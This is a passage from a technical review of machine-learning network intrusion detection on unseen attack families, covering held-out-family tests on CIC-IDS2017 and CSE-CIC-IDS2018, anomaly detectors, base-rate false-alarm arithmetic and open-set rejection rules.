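Results also varied greatly between seeds. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds but only 23% to 26% with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. This may be because flows within a family are often so alike that a small shift in the decision boundary can change how hundreds of them are classified. A researcher who trains a detector only once could therefore report a high or a low detection rate, depending on the seed.

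Password guessing is an exception, because the random forest's detection rate hardly varied between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.3% plus or minus 2.2 points. The family combines two attacks, one on file-transfer logins and one on remote-shell logins. The forest may have caught one and missed the other, but Zaro does not separate them. For the botnet and web attacks, the confidence intervals are often so wide that Zaro draws no conclusions about those families.

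### Anomaly detectors and low-confidence rejection

These failures might come from training on attacks. Zaro tested this with an isolation forest and an autoencoder trained only on benign flows, at the same 1% false-positive rate.

In a second check, Zaro used a simple form of open-set recognition to let the tree models reject uncertain flows. Zaro retrained them with one class for benign traffic and one for each known attack family, then flagged a flow if the most probable class was an attack, or if it was benign but had a low probability.

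| Held-out family | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Random forest with rejection | XGBoost with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.3% | 4.7% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 61.0% | 17.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.6% |
| Botnet | 1.7% | 4.5% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Web attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.1% | 16.9% |
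| Mean of the six | 10.5% | 4.6% | 67.0% | 52.7% |

On average, the anomaly detectors did worse than every classifier, even though their mean AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90. At a 1% false-positive rate, odd but harmless flows push the threshold above the scores of most attacks. Port scans were the exception, because the isolation forest caught more of them than any of the four classifiers did. Each classifier therefore missed some port scans that were detectable from the same features at the same false-positive rate.

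Rejection made the random forest about nine points worse and XGBoost 12.5 points better. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from botnet traffic (221 flows per seed), where its rate rose from 20.6% to 89.9%. Its average gain over the other five families was about one point.

The softmax example suggests why low-confidence rejection adds so little. When benign is the most probable class, rejecting flows with a low benign probability is the same as flagging flows with a high total attack probability, and Zaro found identical detection rates for the two scores at this threshold. The rule measures how benign a flow looks relative to the known attacks, not in absolute terms, so it can only catch a new attack that looks somewhat less benign than usual by that comparison. Zaro did not test stronger rejection methods, so these results don't show that open-set recognition fails in general.

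### The same test on a second dataset

Zaro repeated the main experiment on the corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds and without the FT-Transformer. The three detectors again caught at least 99.9% of known attacks.

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99.9% | 99.3% | 6.0% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 94.3% | 40.6% |
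| Port scan | 44.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
| Password guessing | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |
| Botnet | 100% | 99.9% | 67.0% |
| Web attacks | 55.7% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| Mean of the six | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The detectors rank in the same order, and port scans and web attacks are still hard for the tree models. But XGBoost caught 4% of unseen password guessing in the 2017 data and all of it here, while the 1D-CNN went from catching all of the distributed denial of service to less than half. Knowing an attack's family is therefore little help in predicting whether a detector will catch it when it is new. The outcome also depends on the tools that produced the attack, the other attacks in the training data and the benign traffic around them.

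The second dataset strengthens the general finding, but it is not a very different test from the first. The same institute recorded both datasets using much the same plan, and the same team corrected them.

### Altered copies of known attacks

New attacks are hard to obtain, so some researchers alter the features of known attacks and test whether a detector still catches them. Zaro planned to use altered attacks in place of unseen ones, and added held-out attack families only to check that the altered attacks behaved realistically. They did not, and the paper became about that mismatch.

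For each detector, the table shows the average detection rate on held-out families and the lowest rate across the kinds of alteration that Zaro included in the comparison.

| Detector | Altered known attacks, lowest rate | Held-out families, mean | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
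| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

The altered attacks were easier to detect than the held-out ones for every detector with every seed, even though the comparison favors held-out detection by setting its average against the minimum for altered attacks. The differences on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ranged from 16.5 to 67.9 points.

Testing on altered attacks gives inflated scores, and these results give no good reason to rely on it for ranking detectors either. Altered attacks and held-out families both put the tree models above the neural networks, but the two tests disagree within each pair. XGBoost and the random forest resisted alterations equally well, but the forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks. The FT-Transformer resisted alterations better than the 1D-CNN but did slightly worse on new families. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.60 over the four detectors,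 and Zaro calculated a 21% chance of a correlation at least that strong if the rankings were unrelated. Four detectors are too few to rule out a real relationship.

This result is less surprising given where attacks lie in feature space. An altered attack stays near the original, so the test measures how stable the boundary is close to known attacks. A new family can lie in a different part of the space, where the training data contained no attacks. Zaro recommends reporting both measurements, because resistance to alteration is still useful, but not presenting one as evidence of the other.

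One possible objection is that many of the altered flows were impossible because their statistics contradicted each other. The differences barely changed when Zaro repeated the comparison with consistent statistics, but consistency does not guarantee that real packets could produce every altered flow.

### A near-perfect score with no attacks detected

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*. They mainly wanted to test new features based on entropy, a measure of variety. These features estimate, for example, how much packet sizes vary within a flow and how different the two directions of traffic are. In one experiment, they removed the Infiltration and botnet attacks from CIC-IDS2017, trained a random forest and LightGBM (a boosted-tree model similar to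 XGBoost) on the rest, and tested them on the two missing families and 182,177 benign flows. They trained and tested each model with the usual flow features, with the entropy features and with both together.

None of the six combinations detected any attacks, but their weighted F1 scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.998. The test set contained 159 attack flows, or 0.09% of the total, so the weighted score depended almost entirely on the benign flows. A program that labelled every flow benign would have scored 0.9987, slightly higher than the best trained model.

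The small samples limit what the zero detection rate can show. Only two of the flows were Infiltration, far too few to estimate a rate. The other 157 came from the same botnet on the same network, so they are not independent, and missing all of them is closer to one failure than to 157. Even if they were independent, a detector with a true detection rate of 2% would miss all of them about 4% of the time.

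The result also conflicts with Zaro's, in which a random forest caught 94% of unseen botnet flows. Bouke and colleagues used a stricter threshold, at which their forest flagged about 0.1% of benign flows, but the threshold cannot fully explain the difference. A detector that catches 94% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.93, and their forest's AUROC with the usual features was 0.43, which is worse than chance. The different versions of the data are a more likely cause. Bouke and colleagues used the original release, in which about two thirds of the botnet connections had been rejected and carried no attack, while Zaro used a corrected release and counted such connections as benign.

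### Earlier tests on UNSW-NB15

Some earlier results look much better. In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) held out each of the nine attack families in UNSW-NB15 in turn. They borrowed the term "zero-shot" from research on recognising classes without training examples, and call every held-out family a zero-day attack. They trained a random forest and a small neural network on two versions of the dataset that summarise the same packets, one with the original features and the other with features based on NetFlow, a format that routers commonly export.

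| Held-out family | Neural network, original features | Random forest, original features | Neural network, NetFlow features | Random forest, NetFlow features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 14.8% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Exploits | 90.3% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Analysis | 84.4% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Backdoors | 99.0% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Mean of all nine | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 87.4% |

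The false-positive rates were at or below 0.6% for the results with original features and similarly low for the others, so loose thresholds do not explain the high detection rates. An artefact of the dataset might explain them. Bouke and colleagues found that a single field in UNSW-NB15, the remaining lifetime of packets from the source, separates attacks from benign traffic with an AUROC of 0.989. The separation reflects how the dataset's makers set up their laboratory. Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps but do not mention removing this field. A detector that uses it could catch an unseen family without learning anything about how attacks behave.

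With the NetFlow features, the random forest caught over three times as many Fuzzers flows as before, but its detection rate on Exploits fell by 35 percentage points. The packets were the same in both cases, so whether a detector can catch an unseen attack depends on the features as well as the attack.

To explain the differences between families, Sarhan and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the values of one distribution must move to turn it into another. For each family held out of training, they measured the distance between each feature's distribution in the training data and in the test data, which included that family. The average distance was about 0.2 for most families. With the original features, it was about 0.5 for Fuzzers and Exploits and 1.0 for Generic. They conclude that detectors miss families whose features differ most from those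 of the known attacks.

The paper's own figures support this only partly. Fuzzers and Exploits had similar distances with the original features, but the detectors caught at most 20% of one and at least 90% of the other. Generic had the largest distance, yet the neural network still caught about 96% of it and the random forest caught 59%. The measure also depends on how many flows a family has. Removing a family as large as Generic changes the overall distributions a lot, but removing the few Worms flows could hardly change them, however unusual those flows were. Distance from known attacks is also not enough to determine whether an attack is missed, because an unseen attack can be far from every known attack and still be flagged if it falls on the attack side of the boundary with benign traffic.

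### Learned signatures on an industrial network

In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) designed a better test of whether learning from one attack helps a detector recognize another. They used traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline, where a control system regulates the pressure. Industrial networks ought to suit learned detectors, because machines repeat the same exchanges for years and deviations should stand out. The dataset has 274,628 packets and 35 types of attack in seven categories. The three detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network that reads sequences. All three classified packets rather than flows.

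In the first experiment, Kus and colleagues trained on all attack categories but one, as in an ordinary held-out-family test. The random forest's detection of commands that change the system's settings fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and the neural network's detection of commands that change the state of equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. But when they left out attacks that misuse function codes, the part of a message that tells a device what to do, the random forest and neural network still caught almost 100% of them, while the support vector machine caught 54.1%.

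The second experiment reversed the design and trained each detector on a single category to show which attacks helped with detecting others. The function-code attacks and the reconnaissance attacks use codes that never appear in normal operation, and training on either category usually let the random forest and the neural network detect the other. Two categories that falsify pressure readings were also related. Trained only on the simpler kind of false reading, the random forest caught 55.0% of the more complex kind, and adding the other five categories to its training raised this to only 55.8%.

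Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly learned signatures of particular attacks, like the rules in a signature engine, and that they can detect an unseen attack mainly when it overlaps with one of those attacks. The second experiment supports this more convincingly than a comparison of feature distributions, because it measures the overlap through the detectors themselves. It also shows that the overlap need not follow human-assigned labels. In the settings category, the detectors linked pairs of attacks that changed the same value but rarely linked them to the rest of the category.

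The evidence comes from one pipeline and three detectors, which rank differently here than on office traffic. The random forest was the most accurate on known attacks but often the worst on categories with no closely similar attack in training, where the support vector machine did 8 to 20 points better. Kus and colleagues suspect that models that fit the known attacks very closely are less likely to recognise different ones. Zaro's random forest was the best detector of new families, so a close fit does not always have this effect.

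### When a detector catches an unseen family

The clearest success in Zaro's 2017 results is distributed denial of service, which all four detectors caught completely without having trained on it. Zaro thinks this is probably because the training data still contained similar floods, an explanation that agrees with the overlap Kus and colleagues measured.

The transfer did not work equally well in the other direction. After training on distributed but not ordinary denial of service, the tree models caught about 98% of the ordinary kind and the neural networks about 4%. The neural networks may have done poorly because the distributed attack in this dataset is a single campaign with very uniform traffic, which gave them a narrow pattern to learn. But the tree models had the same training data, so the type of model must matter too.

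Bouke and colleagues found much weaker transfer between the two kinds of flood. They trained LightGBM on the Monday to Thursday traffic of CIC-IDS2017, which includes several denial-of-service tools, and tested it on Friday's. It caught 18.2% of distributed denial-of-service flows, 0.1% of port-scan flows and no botnet flows. They attribute the weak transfer to differences between Friday's flooding tool and the earlier ones. Their detector flagged only 0.03% of benign flows, compared with 1% in Zaro's test, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the flood. Together, the two results suggest that training on a related attack can raise an unseen attack's score without triggering an alert.

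Resemblance to a known attack may not explain every success. On the 2018 data, the tree models caught nearly all botnet traffic and password guessing without having trained on either family. These attacks may share flow statistics with the floods or with each other, despite their different labels. Alternatively, the models may have learned a boundary around benign traffic that was tight enough to exclude most other traffic. A held-out-family test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but training on one family at a time, as Kus and colleagues did, would show which known attacks enabled the models to detect the new ones.

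## Anomaly detection and the cost of false alarms

Classifiers catch some unseen attacks because those attacks resemble ones in the training data. Anomaly detection avoids this dependence by training only on benign traffic. As *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out, such a model should in theory detect known and unseen attacks equally well, because neither kind is in its training data. Benign traffic is also plentiful, and researchers don't have to collect and label attacks.

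The argument works only if benign traffic occupies a compact region that a model can learn, attacks fall outside that region, and most of what falls outside it is malicious. Rimmer and colleagues add that the training traffic must contain no attacks, because the model would learn them as normal. They report a consensus that traffic recorded on a live network never meets this condition without cleaning, often by hand.

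### How three detectors score a flow

An autoencoder's anomaly score is its rebuilding error, usually the average squared difference between a flow's *n* original features *x* and the rebuilt ones *y*:

error = ((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²) / *n*.

Suppose flows have only two features, the numbers of forward and backward packets, each rescaled so that the training values run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the two are always equal in benign traffic. An autoencoder that compresses each flow to a single number can store the average of the two features and rebuild both from it. It rebuilds a benign flow at (0.3, 0.3) exactly, with an error of 0. It rebuilds a flood that receives few replies, at (0.9, 0.1), as (0.5, 0.5). The error is 0.16, which triggers an alert if the threshold is below that.

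An isolation forest consists of many random trees. To build a tree, a program draws a small sample of benign flows, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every flow is alone. A new flow then follows the splits down each tree to the end of a branch. Its score depends on the average number of splits it passes, *h*, and on the typical number for a sample of that size, *c*:

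score = 2^(−*h*/*c*).

With 256 flows per tree, *c* is about 10.2. A flow that passes an average of four splits scores 0.76, and one that passes an average of twelve scores 0.44.

A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the benign flows. In one version, Deep SVDD, a neural network converts each flow into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar flows. Training pulls the embeddings of benign flows towards a central point, as *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) explains, and a flow's anomaly score is its distance from that point. If the alert threshold is set at a distance of 2 because 99% of the benign flows kept out of training lie within it, a flow at a distance of 5 triggers an alert.

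Other detectors use generative models, which estimate how likely benign traffic is to produce a given flow. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) lists these alongside reconstruction and one-class methods. All of these methods score a flow by how unfamiliar it is, which does not directly measure whether it is harmful.

### Whether benign traffic is compact

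Intrusion datasets put web browsing, email, streaming and downloads into one benign class. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, asked whether that class contains distinct subclasses, and whether labelling them would help a classifier. They ran two clustering algorithms on the benign flows of three datasets. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of flows and leaves scattered ones unassigned. Mean Shift moves each point step by step towards the densest area nearby and clusters the points that end up together. Neither algorithm needs the number of clusters in advance.

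Wilkinson and Thomson then trained random forests on the attack labels plus either the single benign class or the new subclasses. For a fair comparison, they did not count confusion between benign subclasses as an error.

| | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters from HDBSCAN | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Clusters from Mean Shift | 5 | 75 | 35 |
| Agreement between the two (1 is perfect) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
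| Accuracy with one benign class | 86.8% | 72.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy with benign subclasses | 86.8% | 72.1% | 99.6% |

They conclude that benign traffic is heterogeneous but that labelling its parts does not improve classification. On NSL-KDD, the F1 score fell from 82.3% to 80.4%.

The number of clusters means little on its own because it depends on HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. Wilkinson and Thomson set this to 10,000 flows after smaller values produced far more clusters in trial runs. Some of the differences between clusters may also come from the laboratory setup used to generate the traffic. In UNSW-NB15, one of the features whose importance differed most clearly between two clusters was the time-to-live value of packets from the source, the same field that makes attacks easy to identify in that dataset.

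The unchanged accuracy is expected, because a random forest can already divide a single class into many separate boxes. An anomaly detector that relies on one central point is less flexible. If benign traffic forms several groups, a boundary wide enough to hold them all also encloses the space between them, where an attack could lie.

In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns many small benign regions. For each benign training flow, a neural network outputs a range for every feature it selects as useful. In one example, an encrypted web flow with 14 forward packets and a mean packet length of 512 bytes produces a rule that accepts 9 to 22 packets and means of 430 to 610 bytes. A second program reduces the overlapping rules to a smaller set that covers the same region. Each server has its own rules, and the detector flags any flow that matches none of the rules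 for its destination.

On six datasets, this detector reached F1 scores of at least 98.79%. Its accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 was 99.65%, compared with 57.1% for *Kitsune* (2018), a widely used detector that combines several small autoencoders. Half of the test flows were attacks, so guessing would have scored 50%. Fu and colleagues blame Kitsune's single threshold, which cannot fit several kinds of benign traffic at once. To test this, they replaced their own rules with one threshold on the network's reconstruction error, and the detection rate fell by almost 22 percentage points.

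These scores probably overstate how well the detector would work elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' flow counts for CIC-IDS2017 match the original release, which has faulty flows and labels. They also split the data at random, which puts near-copies of training flows in the test set. These near-copies probably don't explain most of the result, because training on Monday's benign traffic alone still gave an F1 score of 97.55% on the same test set, although the same automated agents generated the benign traffic every day. Separate rules for each server could also raise the scores because attacks in a laboratory dataset go to a few victim machines, so the destination address partly reveals the label.

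### Whether attacks fall outside

Attacks are more unusual than benign flows on average, but Rimmer and colleagues report that the two distributions overlap strongly. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that a zero-day attack in particular need not look unusual.

Measured detection rates vary widely. Zaro's two anomaly detectors missed about 90% or more of attacks on the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, whereas Fu and colleagues report catching 99.64% on the original release, with fewer false alarms. The two studies used very different models, but they also differed in their data and their use of destination addresses, and neither paper separates these effects.

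Even an attack far from all benign traffic can get a low score. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders and for a simple nonlinear case like the two-feature example above. In that example, the autoencoder learned to rebuild any flow with equal packet counts in both directions. A flow at (5, 5) has five times the largest counts in the training data, but the autoencoder stores 5, rebuilds (5, 5) and gives an error of 0. This can happen because training minimised the error on benign flows without penalising low error on other flows.

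Larger networks can fail in the same way. Many are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes suggest that beyond the edge of the training data, no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can continue a pattern far past that data. Networks with smoother units were less prone to this failure far from the training data, but they sometimes reconstructed points between two groups of normal data too well.

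Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, and searched for inputs that it rebuilt well. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the best-rebuilt training image had an error of 8.47. The fault did not appear with every choice of digits or every random seed. They did not test network traffic, and they searched for failures deliberately, so their results show that such blind spots exist but not how often attacks fall into them. An operator with only benign data cannot reliably find this out beforehand.

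### Whether unusual means malicious

A new application, a reconfigured server or a faulty device can produce traffic that the training data lacked. Rimmer and colleagues say that an anomaly is most probably a false alert. Fu and colleagues' results show that the problem can arise within days. When they trained on Tuesday's benign traffic and tested on later days of the same week, precision was 19.5 points lower if they updated only the rules without retraining the network.

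Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 malicious flows and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are real. At five minutes each, one day's false alarms would take an analyst 833 hours to review.

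In general, if a share *b* of flows is malicious (the base rate), the detection rate is *D* and the false-positive rate is *F*, then

share of alarms that are real = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

This share is the detector's precision. The next table keeps the 100 malicious flows in 1,000,000 and varies the detector.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
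|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching every attack barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth makes that share about nine times as large. Fu and colleagues' detector flagged 99.64% of attacks and 0.34% of benign flows on CIC-IDS2017. On a test set that is half attacks, 99.7% of its alarms would be real. At the base rate in the table, it would raise about 3,400 false alarms for every 100 true ones, so 2.8% of its alarms would be real.

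Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) using a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers. Each day, the site writes 1,000,000 log entries and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten entries. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every affected entry, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection.

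Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, and relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson therefore set a target of 70% detection with at most one false alarm per 100,000 events. The anomaly detectors for which Axelsson could find results had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, though all of those results came from a single 1993 paper. A quarter of a century later, *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* still describes the false-positive rates of anomaly detectors as far too high for practical use.

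The base-rate arithmetic applies to any detector, including a classifier trained on attacks, but its inputs are uncertain. Axelsson called the assumed base rate subjective, and Rimmer and colleagues write that nobody can yet measure base rates reliably on real networks. The rate also depends on the attack. Port scans make up a large part of background traffic, while a careful intruder may produce only a handful of flows in a month. Counting flows can also exaggerate the workload, because software can group a thousand alarms from one misconfigured printer into a single case. Grouping also reduces the number of true alarms, since a flood attack of thousands of flows becomes one incident.

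### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded commercially in product recommendation and character recognition, while anomaly detection was rarely used in working networks. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) summarises their answer, which is that machine learning's strength is "finding activity that is similar to something previously seen". A program that reads handwriting learns from thousands of examples of every letter it will meet, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect.

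*Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* replies that researchers have since developed methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data. It adds that manufacturers now use machine learning to find defects on car assembly lines, where mistakes are also expensive. The comparison is limited because an assembly line makes the same part repeatedly, so a part that looks different is a good sign of a defect, while office traffic changes whenever people adopt new software. Better recognition of unfamiliar inputs would answer Sommer and Paxson's point about similarity, but an unfamiliar flow could still be harmless.

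### Anomaly scores as one signal among several

A detector that raises too many false alarms to work alone can still help rank or confirm other evidence. Rimmer and colleagues report that commercial platforms very rarely use anomaly detection by itself and usually combine it with detectors of known attacks. Other researchers use what they know about the network to filter the alerts afterwards.

Suppose a second source of evidence supports half of the earlier detector's 90 true alarms and 1% of its 9,999 false ones. An analyst who investigates only the supported alarms then has 45 true and about 100 false ones to check, so 31% are real instead of 0.9%. However, the analyst now misses 55 of the 100 malicious flows instead of 10. The gain would also be smaller if the same odd but harmless traffic triggered false alarms in both sources, which may often happen.

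Requiring two sources to agree works better for known attacks than for new ones, because a signature engine is unlikely to flag an attack it has no rule for. An anomaly detector is more useful against unseen attacks when it can raise alarms on its own, and Zaro's isolation forest caught port scans that the classifiers missed. However, every false alarm it adds then reaches the analyst.

### How open-set recognition differs

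Open-set recognition also tries to detect unfamiliar traffic, but its training data include known attacks as well as benign flows. It must still identify the class of any flow that belongs to a known class.

| | Anomaly detection | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Benign flows | Benign flows and labelled attack families |
| Output | A score for how unusual the flow is | A known class, or "unknown" |
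| Question | Does this flow look like normal traffic? | Which known class does this flow belong to, if any? |
| Result for a known port scan, if it works | "Unusual" | "Port scan" |
| Result for an unseen attack, if it works | "Unusual" | "Unknown" |
| Likely result for a new, harmless service | "Unusual" | "Unknown" |

An analyst who receives the label "port scan" knows what to check, while "unusual" could mean anything from a break-in to a software update. Open-set recognition therefore labels a flow "unknown" only when it matches neither benign traffic nor a known attack. Traffic from a new video-call service can still be rejected this way, so the base-rate calculation also applies to rejected flows.

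## Open-set recognition and its rules for rejecting an input

A detector needs a limit on how far each known class extends before it can call a flow "unknown". *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of this problem. The paper covers recognising objects and faces in images, but its definition applies to anything that can be represented as a list of numbers, including a flow.

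### Open space and its risk

Open space is the part of feature space that lies far from all known training examples. A classifier has no good basis for choosing a class there, so it takes a risk whenever it assigns one. Scheirer and colleagues measure this risk for one class at a time. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier assigns input *x* to the class and 0 otherwise. Let *S* be a large ball that contains the class's training examples and the open space *O* around them. The open-space risk is

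*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ₒ *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ₛ *f*(*x*) d*x*.

The first integral gives the volume of open space that the classifier assigns to the class, and the second gives the volume it assigns to the class within the whole ball. The risk is therefore the fraction of the second volume that lies in open space.

Suppose that flows have two features and all training flows lie inside a circle of radius 1, with port scans in the upper half and benign flows in the lower half. The space between this circle and a larger one of radius 10 with the same centre is open space. A support vector machine with a straight boundary through the centre labels the whole upper half of the larger circle as port scans. This region has an area of 50π, and 0.5π of it lies inside the smaller circle, so the open-space risk, the fraction of the region that is open space, is 0.99. With *d* features, the risk is 1 − (*r*/*R*)*ᵈ*,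 where *r* and *R* are the inner and outer radii. With 82 features, as in Zaro's experiments, the risk is 0.9996 even if the outer ball is only 10% wider than the inner one.

A classifier could avoid this risk by rejecting every input, but it would then recognise nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the *f* that minimises

*R*ₒ(*f*) + *λR*ₑ(*f*),

where *R*ₑ is the error on training data from the known classes and *λ* sets how much that error counts. A small *λ* favours tight boundaries that reject some genuine port scans, while a large one leads back towards a closed-set classifier.

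The 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane parallel to the support vector machine's boundary and assigns the class only to inputs between the two. As a ball around the training examples grows, the share of it that lies between the planes shrinks toward zero. But the region between the planes extends without limit, so the classifier can accept inputs that are very far from any training example. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* describes a later, stricter definition of open space as everything more than a distance *r* from every training example. Under this definition, a classifier has zero risk only if it rejects all such inputs.

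Both definitions measure volume because nobody knows where unknown inputs will fall. Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities alike when there is no reason to prefer one. The resulting measure does not count unknown inputs that lie close to known ones. If an unseen attack produces flows close to the port scans, those flows are not in open space, and a classifier with no open-space risk can still label them as port scans.

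### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how many of the classes in a test are unknown:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)).

Target classes are the ones that the classifier has to identify. A value of 0 means that the problem is closed, and values near 1 mean that most test classes are unknown. For a detector that must identify all seven of its training classes in a test with 13 classes,

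openness = 1 − √(2 × 7 / (13 + 7)) = 1 − √0.7 ≈ 0.16.

The square root makes the value rise more gradually as the number of classes grows. Without it, this example would score 0.30.

In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) found that the formula can give a negative value. For example, with three target classes, ten training classes and 15 test classes, it gives 1 − √(20/18). To fix this, they replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes. The two versions agree when every training class is also a target, so the example with seven and 13 classes still gives 0.16.

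Openness depends only on the number of classes, so it does not measure how hard the unknown classes are to recognise. Removing one of Zaro's six attack families from training leaves six training classes and seven test classes, counting benign traffic, for an openness of about 0.04. That value is the same whichever family is removed, but XGBoost caught all the distributed denial-of-service traffic and only about a tenth of the port scans when each was left out of training.

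### Two reasons to reject an input

Models that can reject an input are older than open-set recognition. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace them to 1970 and distinguish two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where a model cannot reliably tell the known classes apart, either because the classes overlap or because the model is too simple to separate them. More examples do not necessarily help. Novelty rejection applies to an input that differs too much from everything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction between regions where the label is ambiguous and regions with little or no training data.

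A detector that rejects only ambiguous inputs still relies on the closed-world assumption, as Geng and colleagues point out.

An example with two features shows how each kind of rule can accept an input that the other rejects. Benign flows cluster around (−2, 0) and denial-of-service flows around (2, 0). A classifier computes the probability of denial of service as 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*)), where *x* is the first feature. One rule rejects a flow if its highest class probability is below 0.9. The other rejects a flow if it is more than 3 units from the nearest class centre.

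| Position of the flow | Highest probability | Distance to nearest centre | Probability rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), between the classes | 0.50 | 2.0 | Reject | Accept |
| (2, 8), far above denial of service | 0.98 | 8.0 | Accept | Reject |
| (0, 8), far from both and between them | 0.50 | 8.2 | Reject | Reject |
| (2, 1), beside denial of service | 0.98 | 1.0 | Accept | Accept |

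The probability rule misses the flow at (2, 8) because the second feature does not help separate the two known classes. The distance rule misses the flow at (0, 0) because it is moderately close to both centres. Using both rules would catch these two flows but would still accept the one at (2, 1), even if it came from an unseen attack.

### The main rejection rules

Published methods differ in what they learn from the known classes and in how they expect unknown inputs to behave.

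| Rule | What is fitted | What is compared with a threshold | Assumption about unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | An ordinary classifier | The highest class probability | They produce flatter probabilities than known inputs |
| Distance | An embedding, with class centres or stored training examples | The distance to the nearest centre or to nearby examples | They lie far from known inputs in the embedding |
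| OpenMax | A classifier, with a mean and a distance curve for each class | The highest probability, after adding an "unknown" class | They lie unusually far from the mean of the class they most resemble |
| One-against-rest (DOC) | A separate yes-or-no output for each class | Each class's own probability | No output gives them a high probability |
| Reconstruction | An autoencoder | The rebuilding error | The autoencoder rebuilds them badly |
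| Separate novelty detector | A model of all known inputs, and an independent classifier | The novelty score | They fall outside the region of known inputs |

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest rule needs only an ordinary classifier and rejects an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) explains that the classifier tends to give one class a high probability when the input is known, but may spread the probability more evenly when it is unknown.

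*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this on images, text and speech. Out-of-distribution examples come from a different source than the training data, and they include examples from unknown classes. The table shows some of the results. AUROC here is the probability that a known input gets a higher maximum probability than an unknown one.

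| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Mean highest probability for unknown inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
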